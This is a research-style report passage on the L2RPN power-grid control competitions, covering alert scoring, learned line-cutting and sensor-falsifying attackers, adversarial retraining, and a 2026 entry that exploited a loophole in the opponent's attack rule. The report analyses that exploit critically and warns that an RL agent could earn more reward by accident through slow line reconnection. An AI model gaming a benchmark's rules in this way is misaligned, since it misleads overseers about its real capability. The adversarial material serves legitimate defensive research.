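In the Paris-region edition, agents did not have to predict when an attack would come. An alert on a line is a forecast that if the opponent cuts that line now, the grid will black out within the hour. If the opponent does not cut the line, the alert is not scored.

Artelys describes alerts as covering a line loss at any time in the next hour. The platform's code is stricter, according to RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward*, a page of the Grid2Op documentation. An alert counts only if the agent issues it in the same step as the cut, before seeing the result, so the agent must renew the alert at every step while the danger lasts. The hour, or 12 steps, is how long the agent has to survive after the cut.

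The default rewards for training are:

| | Alert on the line | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Agent survives the hour | −1 | +1 |
| Agent blacks out within the hour | +2 | −10 |

An agent also gets 1 point for completing the scenario. A blackout with no attack in the preceding hour neither adds nor subtracts points. If the opponent cut several lines in the hour before a blackout, the reward depends on the share of those lines that the agent had raised alerts for, so alerting for one of two lines gives −4.

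A missed blackout costs far more than a needless alert, so an agent should raise an alert even when it expects to survive. Let *p* be the chance that the agent blacks out if the opponent cuts the line. An alert then earns 2*p* − (1 − *p*) on average, while silence earns −10*p* + (1 − *p*). The alert is better when

$$3p - 1 > 1 - 11p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \tfrac{1}{7}$$

An agent that had learned these rewards perfectly would therefore raise an alert whenever it estimated the risk at more than about 14 per cent. Most of its alerts could be needless even if its estimates were correct.

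### The hub again

The hub with two lines to a town shows how the scoring works. In the quiet hour, the town can do without the busier line, Y, but losing X causes a blackout that no switching or redispatch can prevent, because Y would then have to carry all the town's power. The correct forecast is therefore an alert on X alone.

| Alerts | Opponent cuts X | Opponent cuts Y | Average if both cuts are equally likely |
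|---|---|---|---|
| X only | +2 | +1 | 1.5 |
| X and Y | +2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| None | −10 | +1 | −4.5 |
| Y only | −10 | −1 | −5.5 |

An agent that alerted only on the most heavily loaded line would choose Y and get the worst result in the table. An agent that alerted on everything would do fairly well without using any information about the two lines. A good alert score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can predict which losses it would not survive, unless it comes with the number of needless alerts, or at least with the score that blanket alerts would have earned on the same scenarios.

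RTE (2023) supplies an example agent that simulates the loss of every line on which it can raise an alert and counts the resulting overloads. It ranks the lines by that count, breaking ties by the highest loading, and raises alerts on at most the worst 30 per cent. It leaves out any line whose loss would keep all loadings below 0.99. At the hub, it would simulate both cuts and correctly choose X.

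This example agent uses no learned model and simulates only one step, so it does not check whether the controller could repair the damage. It would probably raise too many alerts if attached to a strong controller, for the same reason that the 2021 rules worked less well with the expert. To forecast the controller's own failures, an agent would have to simulate cutting each line in turn and the controller's responses over the following hour.

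### The 2023 results

The scoring code published by RTE (2023) gives alerts a quarter of the total score, with 60 per cent for operation and 15 per cent for the use of renewable energy. It limits the alert score for a scenario to no less than −300. The competition converted alerts into points with a separate routine, so the figures below are not averages of the default rewards. Artelys reports these scores for the top three entries:

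| Entry | Operation | Alerts | Renewables | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 61.52 | 61.13 | 85.10 | 64.96 |
| Second | 61.93 | 48.97 | 98.10 | 64.11 |
| Third | 59.44 | 46.55 | 90.14 | 60.82 |

Artelys finished ahead of the runner-up, by less than one point, because of its alert score. Its lead of about 12 points on alerts counted for three points in the total. The runner-up was slightly better at operation and much better at using renewable energy.

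The company takes its alert score as evidence that its agent was better at predicting its own failures. That is plausible, because the top two agents operated the grid almost equally well. But the white paper does not explain how the agent chose its alerts, and it does not report which lines they concerned or how many were correct, missed or needless. The agent may have had a trained predictor, or it may have simulated line losses more thoroughly than its rivals. Always raising alerts for a few lines known to be dangerous to lose might also have scored well.

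A later agent, developed from a 2023 entry, offers a second comparison. *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory*, a blog article about it, reports results for three ways of coordinating actions across the grid's zones, each tested on 208 scenarios:

| Coordination | Scenarios completed | Operation | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each zone acts independently | 135 | 58.93 | 35.07 |
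| Zones act in order of priority | 150 | 61.50 | 44.61 |
| One agent for the whole grid | 149 | 61.29 | 42.94 |

The three versions rank in the same order on control and on alert scores. In 2021, too, the winning teams had both the best alarm scores and the best operational performance. But much of this relationship comes from how alerts are scored. Under the default rewards, an agent that never raises an alert gains 11 points each time it survives an attack that would previously have been fatal. The article describes no change in how the three versions raised alerts, so the difference in their alert scores may come entirely from surviving more attacks.

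Comparing agents that are about equally good at control avoids most of this problem. Xd_silly and SupremaciaChina completed the same number of weeks in 2021, but their alarm scores were about 14 points apart. The alert scores of the top two agents in 2023 were 12 points apart. Forecasting therefore seems to be partly a separate skill, which a team can improve without making its agent better at running the grid.

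### Predicting failure from the state of the grid

Another approach is to train a separate model to recognise when an agent is about to fail. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024) does this on the 118-substation grid from the 2022 edition. The researchers ran three agents through 1,662 scenarios with ten random seeds each and collected about 40,000 failures. They sorted the failures into five types and trained several models to predict from the grid's state whether the agent would survive or would fail in one, three or five steps.

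The models could tell imminent failure from survival with 87 per cent accuracy, so the state of the grid contains a good deal of information about whether an agent is about to fail. The researchers could also identify which parts of the grid mattered most to the prediction. But the longest warning was 25 minutes, shorter than the 2021 ideal.

A model with 87 per cent accuracy could also give many false warnings in a control room, because the grid is safe at nearly every moment. If the model were wrong about 13 per cent of safe states, it would give more than 250 false warnings in a week of 2,016 steps, while the 2021 attention budget allowed about ten alarms.

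These models also differ from the 2023 alert because they predict whether the agent will fail from the present state, not which line loss would make it fail. One could adapt them by simulating a line loss and using the resulting state as input. The forecast would then include a learned estimate of what the agent can repair, which the one-step simulations lack.

### Warnings in AI4REALNET

The AI4REALNET project has kept the idea of an assistant that warns its operator. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes how the assistant is meant to be used for congestion. It prompts the operator to intervene or flags a situation for a human to solve, ideally a few hours ahead. When it recommends an action, it also reports the predicted effect and its confidence. The operator can accept the recommendation, ask for an explanation or look for another action.

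Slides by AI4REALNET (2026) list an alarm function alongside the reinforcement learning agents in the project's AINETUS platform. LF Energy, the open-source foundation that hosts AINETUS, says the platform will help operators anticipate risks and give them advice that takes uncertainty into account. The foundation classes AINETUS as a "sandbox" project, meaning it is at an early stage. Neither source includes figures on how often the warnings are right.

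*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) applies its framework to GridOptions, a tool that recommends remedial actions to grid operators, and concludes that the tool still needs ways to quantify uncertainty and reliability. The project's 2026 competition did not help develop them, because its score, as Krame Kadurha and colleagues describe it, has no term for alerts.

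None of these results tests whether the policy that runs a grid contains a forecast of its own failures. The value function is the most likely place to find one, since it should fall when a blackout is likely. A fair test would compare alerts from one trained controller's value function with alerts from one-step simulation, counting false alarms as well as correct alerts. It would also need to check whether the value function distinguishes between lines, because a low value for the current state could mean only that demand is high.

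## Can reinforcement learning find the lines whose loss brings down a grid?

In the L2RPN competitions, fixed rules decide which lines the opponent cuts. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, trained attackers to choose the lines instead. They rewarded each attacker for lowering the reward of a grid-controlling agent that had won an earlier round. Baidu's agent survived every test scenario when nothing attacked it, but lasted an average of 35 minutes against a learned attacker. The attacker may not have needed to learn much about the grid to do this.

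### Training an attacker

The attacker plays the controller's game with the sign of the reward reversed. Let *J*(*θ*, *θ*′) be the total reward the controller can expect, where *θ* stands for the controller's parameters and *θ*′ for the attacker's. The attacker tries to reach

$$\min_{\theta'} J(\theta, \theta')$$

while *θ* stays fixed. Its only kind of action is to disconnect a line. To the attacker, the controller is part of the environment, like demand or the weather, so training measures the harm a cut does after the controller has responded.

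Pan and colleagues used the 14-substation and 36-substation grids. They let attackers cut about a sixth of the lines, roughly ten of the 59 on the larger grid, and allowed one cut every 50 steps, or a little over four hours. They excluded lines that caused an immediate blackout when cut. Each test covered ten scenarios of up to 864 steps, or three days. For comparison, they also ran an attacker that picked lines at random and one that favoured lines carrying a lot of power, somewhat like the 2020 opponent.

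The agents survived for these average numbers of steps:

| Agent and grid | No attacks | Random cuts | Cuts favouring busy lines | Learned cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, 14 substations | 813 | 343 | 322 | 160 |
| KAIST, 36 substations | 738 | 55 | 44 | 35 |
| Baidu, 36 substations | 864 | 104 | 155 | 7 |

Each row uses a different environment, so results can be compared fairly only within a row. In most runs, a learned attacker caused a blackout with a single cut.

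### How much the choice of line mattered

Baidu's agent provides the clearest evidence that an attacker learned to choose its targets. The agent lasted 104 steps against the random attacker but only 7 against the learned one. Both attackers had the same list of lines and could cut them equally often, so most of the difference must come from which lines they cut.

A rough calculation shows how hard the choice was. Suppose that the random attacker makes its first cut at the start, that each cut has the same chance *q* of being fatal, and that a fatal cut takes *d* steps to black out the grid. The average survival time is then

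$$T = d + 50\,\frac{1-q}{q}$$

because (1 − *q*)/*q* is the average number of cuts the agent survives before the fatal one. If *d* is 7, as the learned attacker's result suggests, a survival time of 104 steps gives a *q* of about 0.34. So about a third of the random cuts were fatal. If the same lines were dangerous in every scenario, that would be three or four of the ten, and an attacker that found one of them and always cut it would do about as well as the learned attacker did.

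KAIST's agent was so fragile under random cuts that a learned attacker had little room to do more damage. On the 36-substation grid, random cuts reduced its survival from 738 steps to 55, and learned cuts reduced it to 35. By the same formula, the chance that a random cut was fatal was between about 0.5 and 0.7, depending on *d*. The learned attacker beat the one that favoured busy lines by only 9 steps, with standard errors of 6 and 4. KAIST's team had built the agent for the 2020 round that had no opponent, which probably explains much of its fragility.

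On the 14-substation grid, the same agent lasted about half as long under learned cuts as under random ones. This is better evidence of targeting, although 160 steps were enough for at least three cuts.

These tests were much harsher than the competition. If a third of all cuts had been fatal in the competition, Baidu's agent would have had about a 6 per cent chance of surviving a week with seven cuts, but it did far better than that in 2020. Pan and colleagues' attackers could make almost six cuts a day, which gave the agent less time to restore the grid. The lines on their list may also have been more dangerous to lose.

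Baidu's agent survived longer when the opponent favoured busy lines (155 steps) than when it cut lines at random (104 steps). Baidu's team had prepared the agent for an opponent that favoured stressed lines, so it may have been readier for these cuts. The busiest lines may also not have been the most important ones, as in the example of the hub with two lines to a town.

### Attackers that work against other agents

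An attacker might succeed only by exploiting a quirk of the agent it trained against. To check this, Pan and colleagues trained attackers against three agents on the 36-substation grid and then tested every attacker on every agent. Besides KAIST's agent, they used the "Nanyang" agent, which had come third in the same 2020 round, and a much weaker baseline trained by a form of Q-learning. The agents survived for these numbers of steps:

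| Attacker trained against | KAIST's agent | Nanyang agent | Weak baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 790 | 451 | 128 |
| KAIST's agent | 18 | 98 | 27 |
| Nanyang agent | 118 | 186 | 27 |
| Weak baseline | 444 | 409 | 25 |

For each attacker, the researchers ran three attacks and kept the lowest score. This probably explains why KAIST's agent lasts 18 steps here but 35 in the earlier test.

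The attacker trained against KAIST's agent reduced the Nanyang agent's survival from 451 steps to 98, doing more damage than the attacker trained against the Nanyang agent itself. The attacker trained against the weak baseline left KAIST's agent running for 444 steps. A weak agent tends to fail no matter which line the attacker cuts, so the attacker has little chance to learn which cuts are worst.

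Pan and colleagues conclude from this that keeping a controller's code secret is not a sufficient defence, because someone could train an attacker against a different agent. They also infer that their attackers learn "some concept of 'critical lines'" rather than the oddities of one controller.

The ranking of the attackers supports this inference. The attacker trained against KAIST's agent did the most damage to both of the stronger agents, followed by the one trained against the Nanyang agent and then the one trained against the baseline. Attacks on some lines evidently harmed both agents more than attacks on others, even though different teams had built the agents.

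However, the transfer test had no random attacker. Random cuts had brought KAIST's agent down to 55 steps in the earlier test, so they might well have brought the Nanyang agent down to about 98. The fall from 451 to 98 may therefore show only that the Nanyang agent was fragile too.

An attacker trained against one agent can also be less effective than random cuts against another. KAIST's agent lasted 444 steps when facing the attacker trained against the baseline, about eight times as long as it had lasted against random cuts. This attacker had probably learned to target lines that the baseline needed but KAIST's agent could manage without.

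An attacker can succeed without learning a general concept. It may have learned to cut the same line every time, or it may have learned how the most dangerous line changes with demand and switching. Pan and colleagues illustrate the inference with a single cut on the 14-substation grid that pushes three other lines over their limits, which fits either explanation. Comparing each learned attacker with one that always cuts the line the learned attacker cuts most often would help distinguish the two explanations, but Pan and colleagues did not run that test.

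A short fixed list of lines might often be enough. In *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to stop cascades by deliberately opening lines, one at a time. They found that the lines that mattered varied with the state of the grid but usually formed a small subset. The agent opened these lines to protect the grid, so the result does not apply directly to attacks, but it suggests that learning to recognise a few important lines could help an agent a lot.

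Dwivedi, Tajer and colleagues (2024), in *RL for Mitigating Cascading Failures*, also trained an agent to protect a grid by switching lines. They warn that agents that try switches at random during training can quickly cause severe overloads and blackouts, so they used line-outage distribution factors to steer their agent towards openings that relieve the most heavily loaded line. On a 36-substation grid, their agent survived an average of 6,657 of 8,062 steps, compared with 5,929 for an agent that explored at random and 4,734 for doing nothing. About nine in ten of their agent's decisions were to open a line.

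### Looking for weak points without a trained controller

In *Automating Power Networks*, a workshop version of the work, Pan, Lee and Zhang call their results the first evidence that learned attackers are effective against agents that run power networks. Researchers had already used reinforcement learning to find weak points in the grids themselves. In *Q-Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Smart Grid Against Sequential Topology Attacks* (2017), Yan, He and colleagues used it to look for damaging sequences of line cuts on three standard test systems. The goal was to cause the most damage with the fewest cuts, and their program learned by attacking a simulated grid in which overloads could cascade.

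Learning is more useful for finding sequences of cuts than for finding single cuts. On a grid with 186 lines, testing each cut on its own takes only 186 simulations, but there are more than six million ordered sequences of three. Sami and Naeini (2023), in *Machine Learning Applications in Cascading Failure Analysis in Power Systems*, list reinforcement learning, greedy search and genetic algorithms among the ways to search such large sets. Pan and colleagues' attackers faced a much smaller problem, since one cut from a list of about ten was usually enough. Simulating each of those cuts and the controller's response would have been a useful comparison.

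Researchers with an accurate grid model can also calculate a damaging attack by optimisation. Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, did this for attacks that reduce generator output. Their program first finds the cheapest normal operating plan and then the attack that would disrupt it most, measured by cost, overloads and voltage violations. A reinforcement learning agent learns to limit the damage with batteries and, once trained, chooses a response in 0.21 milliseconds.

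In this design, the program chooses the attack before the batteries respond, so it finds the worst attack on a grid without that defence. A different attack may be worst once the batteries can help. Pan and colleagues' attackers learn from what happens after the controller has acted, so they can discover that a severe-looking cut is easy for the controller to correct or that a milder one is not.

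### False readings

An attacker can also falsify the data the agent receives instead of attacking the grid directly. The agent may then cause a blackout by taking the wrong action or by doing nothing when it should act. In *Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Topology Optimization*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2021) designed disturbances to minimise the performance of agents that switch lines and substations. The agents performed significantly worse in simulations on a 14-substation and a 118-substation grid. The drop in performance was especially severe when one of the researchers' proposed vulnerability indices took abnormal values, so a defender might be able to use that index as a warning sign.

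Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) note in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* that the threat Zheng and colleagues describe depends on full access to the agent's neural network. The method used by Chen, Arnold and colleagues needs only the agent's responses to different readings. On an L2RPN task, small targeted errors in these readings reduced an agent's average survival from about 18 steps to 5, while random errors of the same size reduced it to about 14.

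This agent was weak and lasted only 90 minutes even with correct data, and its survival times varied so much that the drop to 14 steps means little. Its weakness came from having almost equal value estimates for the best few actions, so a small error in the readings could change which action ranked first.

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* tests a stronger agent, from Lehna and colleagues' work, on the 14-substation grid. The agent's total reward and survival time usually stayed above 90 per cent of normal when its readings had random faults, and also when they had small targeted errors at every step. A program that learned when and how to disturb the readings cut both measures to below 30 per cent of normal. It changed about 53 of the agent's actions per 1,000 steps, while the small targeted errors changed fewer than two.

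The comparison was uneven, however. The small targeted errors could change a reading by at most 10 per cent, but the learned program could also replace readings with zero or a very large number. Its designers had also given it a shortlist of promising disturbances, chosen by a greedy search based on the one used to build action libraries for controllers. So some of its success came from the shortlist and more powerful disturbances, not better timing.

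These studies reveal weak points in the agents, which need not be weak points in the grid. An agent may react badly to a false reading from a line that the grid could easily do without. Line cuts make the two harder to tell apart, because a blackout may result from the loss of an important line, a poor response by the agent, or both.

An attacker's success against several agents doesn't prove that it has learned about the grid, because agents can evidently share weaknesses of their own. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Emergency Control* (Wan et al., 2022) reports that attacks on emergency-control agents also transfer when they falsify the agents' observations without directly altering the grid. Learning about the grid is still a plausible explanation for transfer when the attack physically removes a line.

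### Retraining the controller

Pan and colleagues also used their learned attacker to improve the defence. They trained KAIST's agent for 100 rounds without attacks and then for another 100 while an attacker cut lines. To see whether a learned attacker made a better training partner than a simpler one, they repeated this with random cuts and with cuts favouring busy lines. The resulting agents survived for these average numbers of steps:

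| Attacks during retraining | No attacks | Random cuts | Cuts favouring busy lines | Learned cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random cuts | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Cuts favouring busy lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned cuts | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Retraining against the learned attacker raised the agent's survival under that attacker's cuts from 46 steps to 333. Its survival without attacks rose from 738 steps to the maximum of 864, so it completed all ten scenarios. It also ran the grid more cheaply. Retraining against the simpler attackers gave the agent some protection from random cuts but none from the learned attacker's, so extra training alone does not explain the improvement.

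The agent retrained on learned cuts also did best against the other two attackers, so it had not merely memorised a response to one fixed series of attacks. But because all the attackers chose from the same short list of lines, it may have learned to handle the loss of a few particular lines that the random attacks also cut.

In one example, Pan and colleagues tested the agent with the same cut before and after retraining. With the original agent, one line was overloaded a step after the cut, and by the sixth step the overloads had spread to several others. The retrained agent spread the power more evenly and kept the grid running. It had become better at responding to the cut, but the test does not show whether it had also become better at preparing the grid beforehand.

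The gain in ordinary performance contrasts with van der Sar and colleagues' experiment, in which training with an opponent made an agent much worse when nothing attacked it. One likely reason for the difference is that Pan and colleagues started from an agent that could already run the grid. They found training from random parameters difficult. An agent that cannot yet handle normal demand may gain little from losing an important line every few hours.

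The 333 steps probably overstate how robust the retrained agent is. Pan and colleagues set out the full problem as

$$\max_{\theta}\,\min_{\theta'}\, J(\theta, \theta')$$

in which the controller must do well against the most damaging attacker for that particular controller. They simplified it by keeping the attacker fixed, because earlier research had found that training both in turn was slow and did not make agents more robust. But they report no test in which a new attacker trains against the improved controller. Such an attacker might find other cuts that the controller still handles badly. Even against the old attacker, the retrained agent lasted little more than a day on average.

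*A cascading policy learning framework for enhancing power grid resilience* raises the same concern about power grids in general, that adversarial training may leave a system exposed to attacks unlike those it trained against. Testing a controller on an attack absent from its training is a partial check. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) does this for two methods of disturbing a voltage controller's readings. A new attacker that can adapt to the finished controller would be a harder test.

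*ROAM* (2026) comes closer to the full problem, though its attacker falsifies sensor readings rather than cutting lines. The attacker first trains against a fixed defender, whose latest action it can see. The defender then trains against that attacker, and the attacker trains again to exploit any new weaknesses. This covers the step that Pan and colleagues left for later, but one more round of attacks cannot show that the defender is safe from a new attacker.

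The 2026 L2RPN competition still used fixed attack rules. Krame Kadurha and colleagues propose replacing them with attackers that have explicit goals, information and resources, and choose when and where to strike to maximize lost supply or costs. They suggest training future controllers against several such attackers and measuring whether this improves survival without making operation too slow or expensive.

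## What did a top-five entry in the 2026 challenge gain from knowing the attack rules?

Krame Kadurha and colleagues used a loophole in the attack rules of the 2026 competition. A region's opponent cancelled its attack if any line it could target was already disconnected, so the team's program kept one of those lines disconnected in every region. Over 764 practice weeks, this reduced attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised the number of completed weeks from 679 to 706.

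Opening the lines reduced the number of failed weeks by about a third, from 85 to 58. The program still completed 89 per cent of the weeks without opening them, so most of its success did not depend on doing so.

### The 2026 opponent

The competition grid has 118 substations, 186 lines and 62 generators. The opponents can cut only 22 of the lines, with six, ten and six in the three regions. Each region's opponent waits an average of 30 hours between attacks and keeps a line out for an average of two hours. At those averages, each region should have about five attacks a week and the whole grid about 16.

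To choose a target, an opponent ranks the *n* attackable lines in its region from the least loaded (*k* = 0) to the most loaded (*k* = *n* − 1). The chance of picking the line with rank *k* is proportional to

$$4^{k/(n-1)}$$

The most loaded line is four times as likely to be the target as the least loaded one. Their chances are about 30 and 7 per cent in a region with six attackable lines, and about 18 and 5 per cent in a region with ten. Only the ranking by load matters, so a line at 0.95 is no more likely to be cut than a line at 0.60 if each is the most loaded in its region.

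The attack rules are a substitute for an "oracle" that would simulate every possible cut and the agent's response to it, then make the worst one. The developers of Grid2Op considered an oracle too hard to build, so they used rules of thumb instead. An agent's designers can study these rules and plan around them.

### How the program picks an action

While every line's loading is at or below 0.90, the program mostly tidies up, for example by restoring wind and solar output that it had cut back. Above 0.90, it forecasts the next ten minutes on the assumption that it does nothing. If the forecast peak is below 1.30, it normally considers only changes to generation, storage and renewable output. Otherwise it searches a wider set of actions:

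- 907 substation arrangements, at 40 substations, that had relieved stressed grids in earlier simulations
- small changes near the overload, which move one to three elements to a substation's second busbar
- up to three line openings, which it selects with distribution factors
- changes to generation, storage and renewable output

The 907 arrangements are a small fraction of the more than 70,000 that *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025) reports for the 2022 grid, which is the same size.

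The program simulates each candidate for two steps with a full AC power flow, applying the action once and then doing nothing. It gives each simulated state a cost:

$$\Psi = -\sum_\ell [1-\rho_\ell]_+^2 + 200\sum_\ell \left(1 + 3\,\frac{\min(\kappa_\ell, 3)}{3}\right)[\rho_\ell - 1]_+^2$$

Here *ρ*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the loading of line ℓ, *κ*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the number of consecutive steps it has been overloaded, and [ ]<sub>+</sub> sets negative values to zero. A line with a loading of 0.5 lowers the cost by 0.25. A line at 1.1 raises it by 4 in its first step of overload and by 8 in its third, when it is close to tripping. The program takes the higher of the two steps' costs and adds small penalties for wasted renewable energy and, when the grid is not under stress, for redispatch.

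It starts with the candidate that has the lowest simulated cost, then tries adding the best action from each of the other regions and the best change to generation or storage. It keeps only the additions that lower the simulated cost further.

Two optimisers propose the changes to generation, storage and renewable output. One is OptimCVXPY, which RTE published in 2023. The team wrote the other as a *convex* problem, in which any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best overall, so a solver can find it quickly. This second optimiser starts from the flows observed on the grid and uses distribution factors to predict how each adjustment would change them. It penalises overloads heavily, wasted renewable energy less, and redispatch very little.

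This procedure has no learned decision rule, although the team used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to help with the coding.

### What each part contributed

Krame Kadurha and colleagues switched off one part at a time and reran the same 764 weeks. The full program completed 706 of them.

| Part switched off | Weeks completed | Completed only with the part | Completed only without it | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
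| OptimCVXPY | 631 | 89 | 14 | < 10<sup>−13</sup> |
| Opening one attackable line per region | 679 | 60 | 33 | 0.007 |
| The team's own optimiser | 682 | 43 | 19 | 0.003 |
| Eight-step check during overloads | 688 | 34 | 16 | 0.015 |
| Preparation for announced outages | 689 | 23 | 6 | 0.002 |
| Small changes near the overload | 689 | 42 | 25 | 0.050 |
| Keeping generators able to reduce output | 697 | 34 | 25 | 0.30 |

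The *p*-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one in the two middle columns if the part made no difference. The team tested nine parts, including two that use distribution factors and had no detectable effect. A strict correction for nine tests would require a *p*-value below about 0.0056, and the value for the line openings is slightly higher. The line openings certainly prevented attacks, but it is a little less certain that they affected completions.

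OptimCVXPY made the largest difference, but it completed only 70 weeks when it ran the grid alone. It failed in another 485 weeks because the generators could not make the changes it requested. In the full program, a simulation screens its proposals first.

The program also uses what the team knew about the opponent's targets. It can simulate the loss of the most loaded attackable line, which is the most likely next target, and adjust generation beforehand if the result looks severe. Before the competition, the team had also identified two weak points in the grid, attackable lines whose loss was especially dangerous, and stored a protective substation arrangement for each. The table doesn't show how much either precaution helped.

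### Holding a line open

The team used its knowledge of the grid to find the lines that the grid could most easily do without, and held those open. It simulated opening the attackable lines in a range of grid states and, in each region, picked the one that left the lowest peak loading on average. It ruled out any line whose removal would split the grid or leave another attackable line as the only link between two parts of it.

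The program opens these lines whenever the highest loading is at or below 0.95. It does not simulate the result first, so it may open a line when that is unsafe. It also leaves a region's only open attackable line open unless some line on the grid is overloaded.

The way the opponent schedules attacks makes the trick even more effective. It draws each region's attack times at the start of the week. If an attack comes due while an attackable line is out, the opponent cancels the attack but doesn't reset its countdown, so it tries again at the next step and uses up the next scheduled attack. With about five attacks scheduled for the week, an open line could use them all up in less than half an hour. The program can't see the schedule, so it can't tell when it is safe to close the line again.

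The comparison between 62 and 2,378 attacks understates how much the program depends on the loophole. When the team switched off the deliberate line openings, it kept the rule against reconnecting, so after a first attack the program could still leave the damaged line disconnected and be protected from the next one. It faced about three attacks a week, compared with the nominal 16, although the opponent's budget limits and early blackouts may explain some of the gap. The team reports no run with both parts switched off. The program might complete fewer than 679 weeks without the loophole.

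On the other hand, an open line may have caused the failure in some of the 33 weeks that the program completed only without the openings. Others are probably due to chance, since switching off almost any part of the program changed the outcome of dozens of weeks, some for the better and some for the worse.

### Why this is not knowledge of the grid

A second set of open lines worked about as well as the first. The competition let programs retrain on new data, and the team used this step to compare its original lines with an entirely different set. In the validation phase, the alternative scored 16.5 points higher on ten practice weeks, so the program adopted it. The score over the 208 validation weeks then rose by only 0.78 points, well within the noise. In the final phase, the alternative scored 4.2 points lower on that phase's ten practice weeks, so the program kept the original lines.

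Ten weeks are too few to choose reliably between sets of lines. But if the sets protect the grid about equally well, the protection probably comes from having any attackable line out of service.

In the published Grid2Op code, this type of opponent instead cancels an attack only if *all* the attackable lines are out, and otherwise chooses among those still in service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues describe the competition's opponent as cancelling if *any* is out, and the fall in attacks fits their description. Under the published rule, the physics of the grid would be the same, but opening three lines would leave 19 others that could still be attacked, so the program would face attacks on a weakened grid.

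Suppose three identical lines, each able to carry 50 MW, supply a town that uses 90 MW. With all three in service, each carries 30 MW, at a loading of 0.6. If one fails, the other two carry 45 MW each, at 0.9, so the town is safe. If the program instead opens one line on purpose, the other two also run at 0.9, which looks acceptable, and under the competition's rule nobody can attack them. An attacker who ignored that rule could cut one of the two and leave the last line with 90 MW, at a loading of 1.8. That line would trip within minutes and black out the town.

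Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker free to choose another line could exploit the lost redundancy. Their method of choosing the lines limits this risk somewhat, since it avoids leaving any other attackable line as the sole link. But it gives no such protection to the 164 lines that are not on the opponents' lists. Nobody has reported how the program would perform against an attacker that could cut any remaining line while the three were open.

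### Reconnecting lines did worse than doing nothing

The loophole also reversed the usual ranking of the two simplest agents. An agent that did nothing completed 152 of the 764 weeks, while one that only reconnected lines completed 92. In the 2020 competition, reconnecting lines had been clearly better than doing nothing, both with and without attacks.

Attacks probably explain much of the reversal. The agent that only reconnected lines was attacked 3,513 times, compared with 1,226 for the agent that did nothing. A do-nothing agent never reconnects an attacked line, which protects the region from further attacks. Reconnecting the line restores the grid's capacity but also exposes the region to attack again.

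An agent trained by reinforcement learning in this environment could discover the same advantage by accident. It would earn more reward whenever it was slow to reconnect a line, and its designers might mistake the extra reward for skill at surviving attacks. They could check by counting how many attacks occurred, as Krame Kadurha and colleagues did. The team notes that its counts measure exposure to attacks, not the ability to withstand them.

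### The learned parts that the team dropped

Earlier versions of the program included three learned parts, none of which produced a detectable improvement. One proposed extra actions for the simulator to test, but any gain was too small to detect on the team's test set. Another, a value function that ranked the candidate actions, at best matched the hand-written cost formula. The third, a policy that picked actions directly without comparing them in simulation, performed worse after training than before.

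The program's two-step simulation covers only ten minutes, so the team trained value functions to predict whether the grid would survive outages 40 to 200 steps ahead, or roughly 3 to 17 hours. It tried linear models and gradient-boosted ones, which combine many small decision trees.

The team measured the models by the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC). Given a pair of possible actions in the same state, one that leads to survival and one that leads to failure, the AUC is the probability that the model ranks the surviving action higher. A perfect model would score 1 and random guessing would score 0.5. The team's models scored between 0.57 and 0.61, so even the best got about 39 in every 100 pairs wrong.

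One possible reason is that the candidate actions in any one state lead to similar outcomes. A model can easily learn that a winter evening is riskier than a summer night, but that won't help it choose between two actions on the same winter evening. The fault-detection models for the 2022 grid, which recognised imminent failure with 87 per cent accuracy, had an easier task because they compared different states and predicted failures at most 25 minutes ahead.

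These scores are evidence against the particular models, inputs and training labels that Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried. They say the scores are not evidence against learned control in general. A graph neural network trained on much more data might do better. Still, the scores don't support the idea that a value function readily learns which actions will leave a grid able to survive a later outage.

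Experience from past runs did help the program prepare for announced outages. The team first ranked substation arrangements by the loading a simulation predicted just after the outage. This favoured arrangements that failed later, because one step is too short to show whether an overload will clear. The team then tested arrangements on outages in historical scenarios and stored those that survived. For one line's outage, it stored 246 arrangements of a single substation. These preparations changed the program's actions in only 68 of the 764 weeks, but without them it completed 17 fewer weeks.

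### The other entries

Neither the organisers nor the other top-five teams appear to have described those teams' methods publicly, so it is unknown whether any of them used reinforcement learning. Bessa lists several kinds of reinforcement learning agent in the AI4REALNET project's software, including distributed agents and agents based on graph neural networks, but gives no competition results for them.

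Krame Kadurha and colleagues report that their program took 17,384 seconds for 208 weeks in the validation phase, or about 84 seconds a week. The other four top entries took between 6,744 and 57,763 seconds. Only one of them had a better ratio of score to computing time. That entry scored lower than theirs, so theirs must have ranked fourth or higher at that stage.

A fast entry could be a trained network or a short list of rules, so speed is weak evidence of method. It is also unknown whether the other teams noticed the loophole, so the ranking may not show which program would best withstand attacks.

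## Does learning to keep a grid running entail learning how to make it fail?

An agent can learn to run a grid well without learning how to make it fail. It has to find a good action in each state, which it can do without ranking the actions it rejects. An attacker has to find the worst action. Researchers have proved that some kinds of competent agent must have a model of their surroundings, which would include the effects of harmful actions. L2RPN agents do not meet the conditions of those theorems, so what they learn about failure depends on how their designers train them.

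### Where the knowledge could be

An L2RPN agent can store knowledge of the grid in its action library, policy, value function and forward simulator.

The library lists only helpful actions. The designers discarded tens of thousands of others, in which the harmful actions are mixed with many harmless ones.

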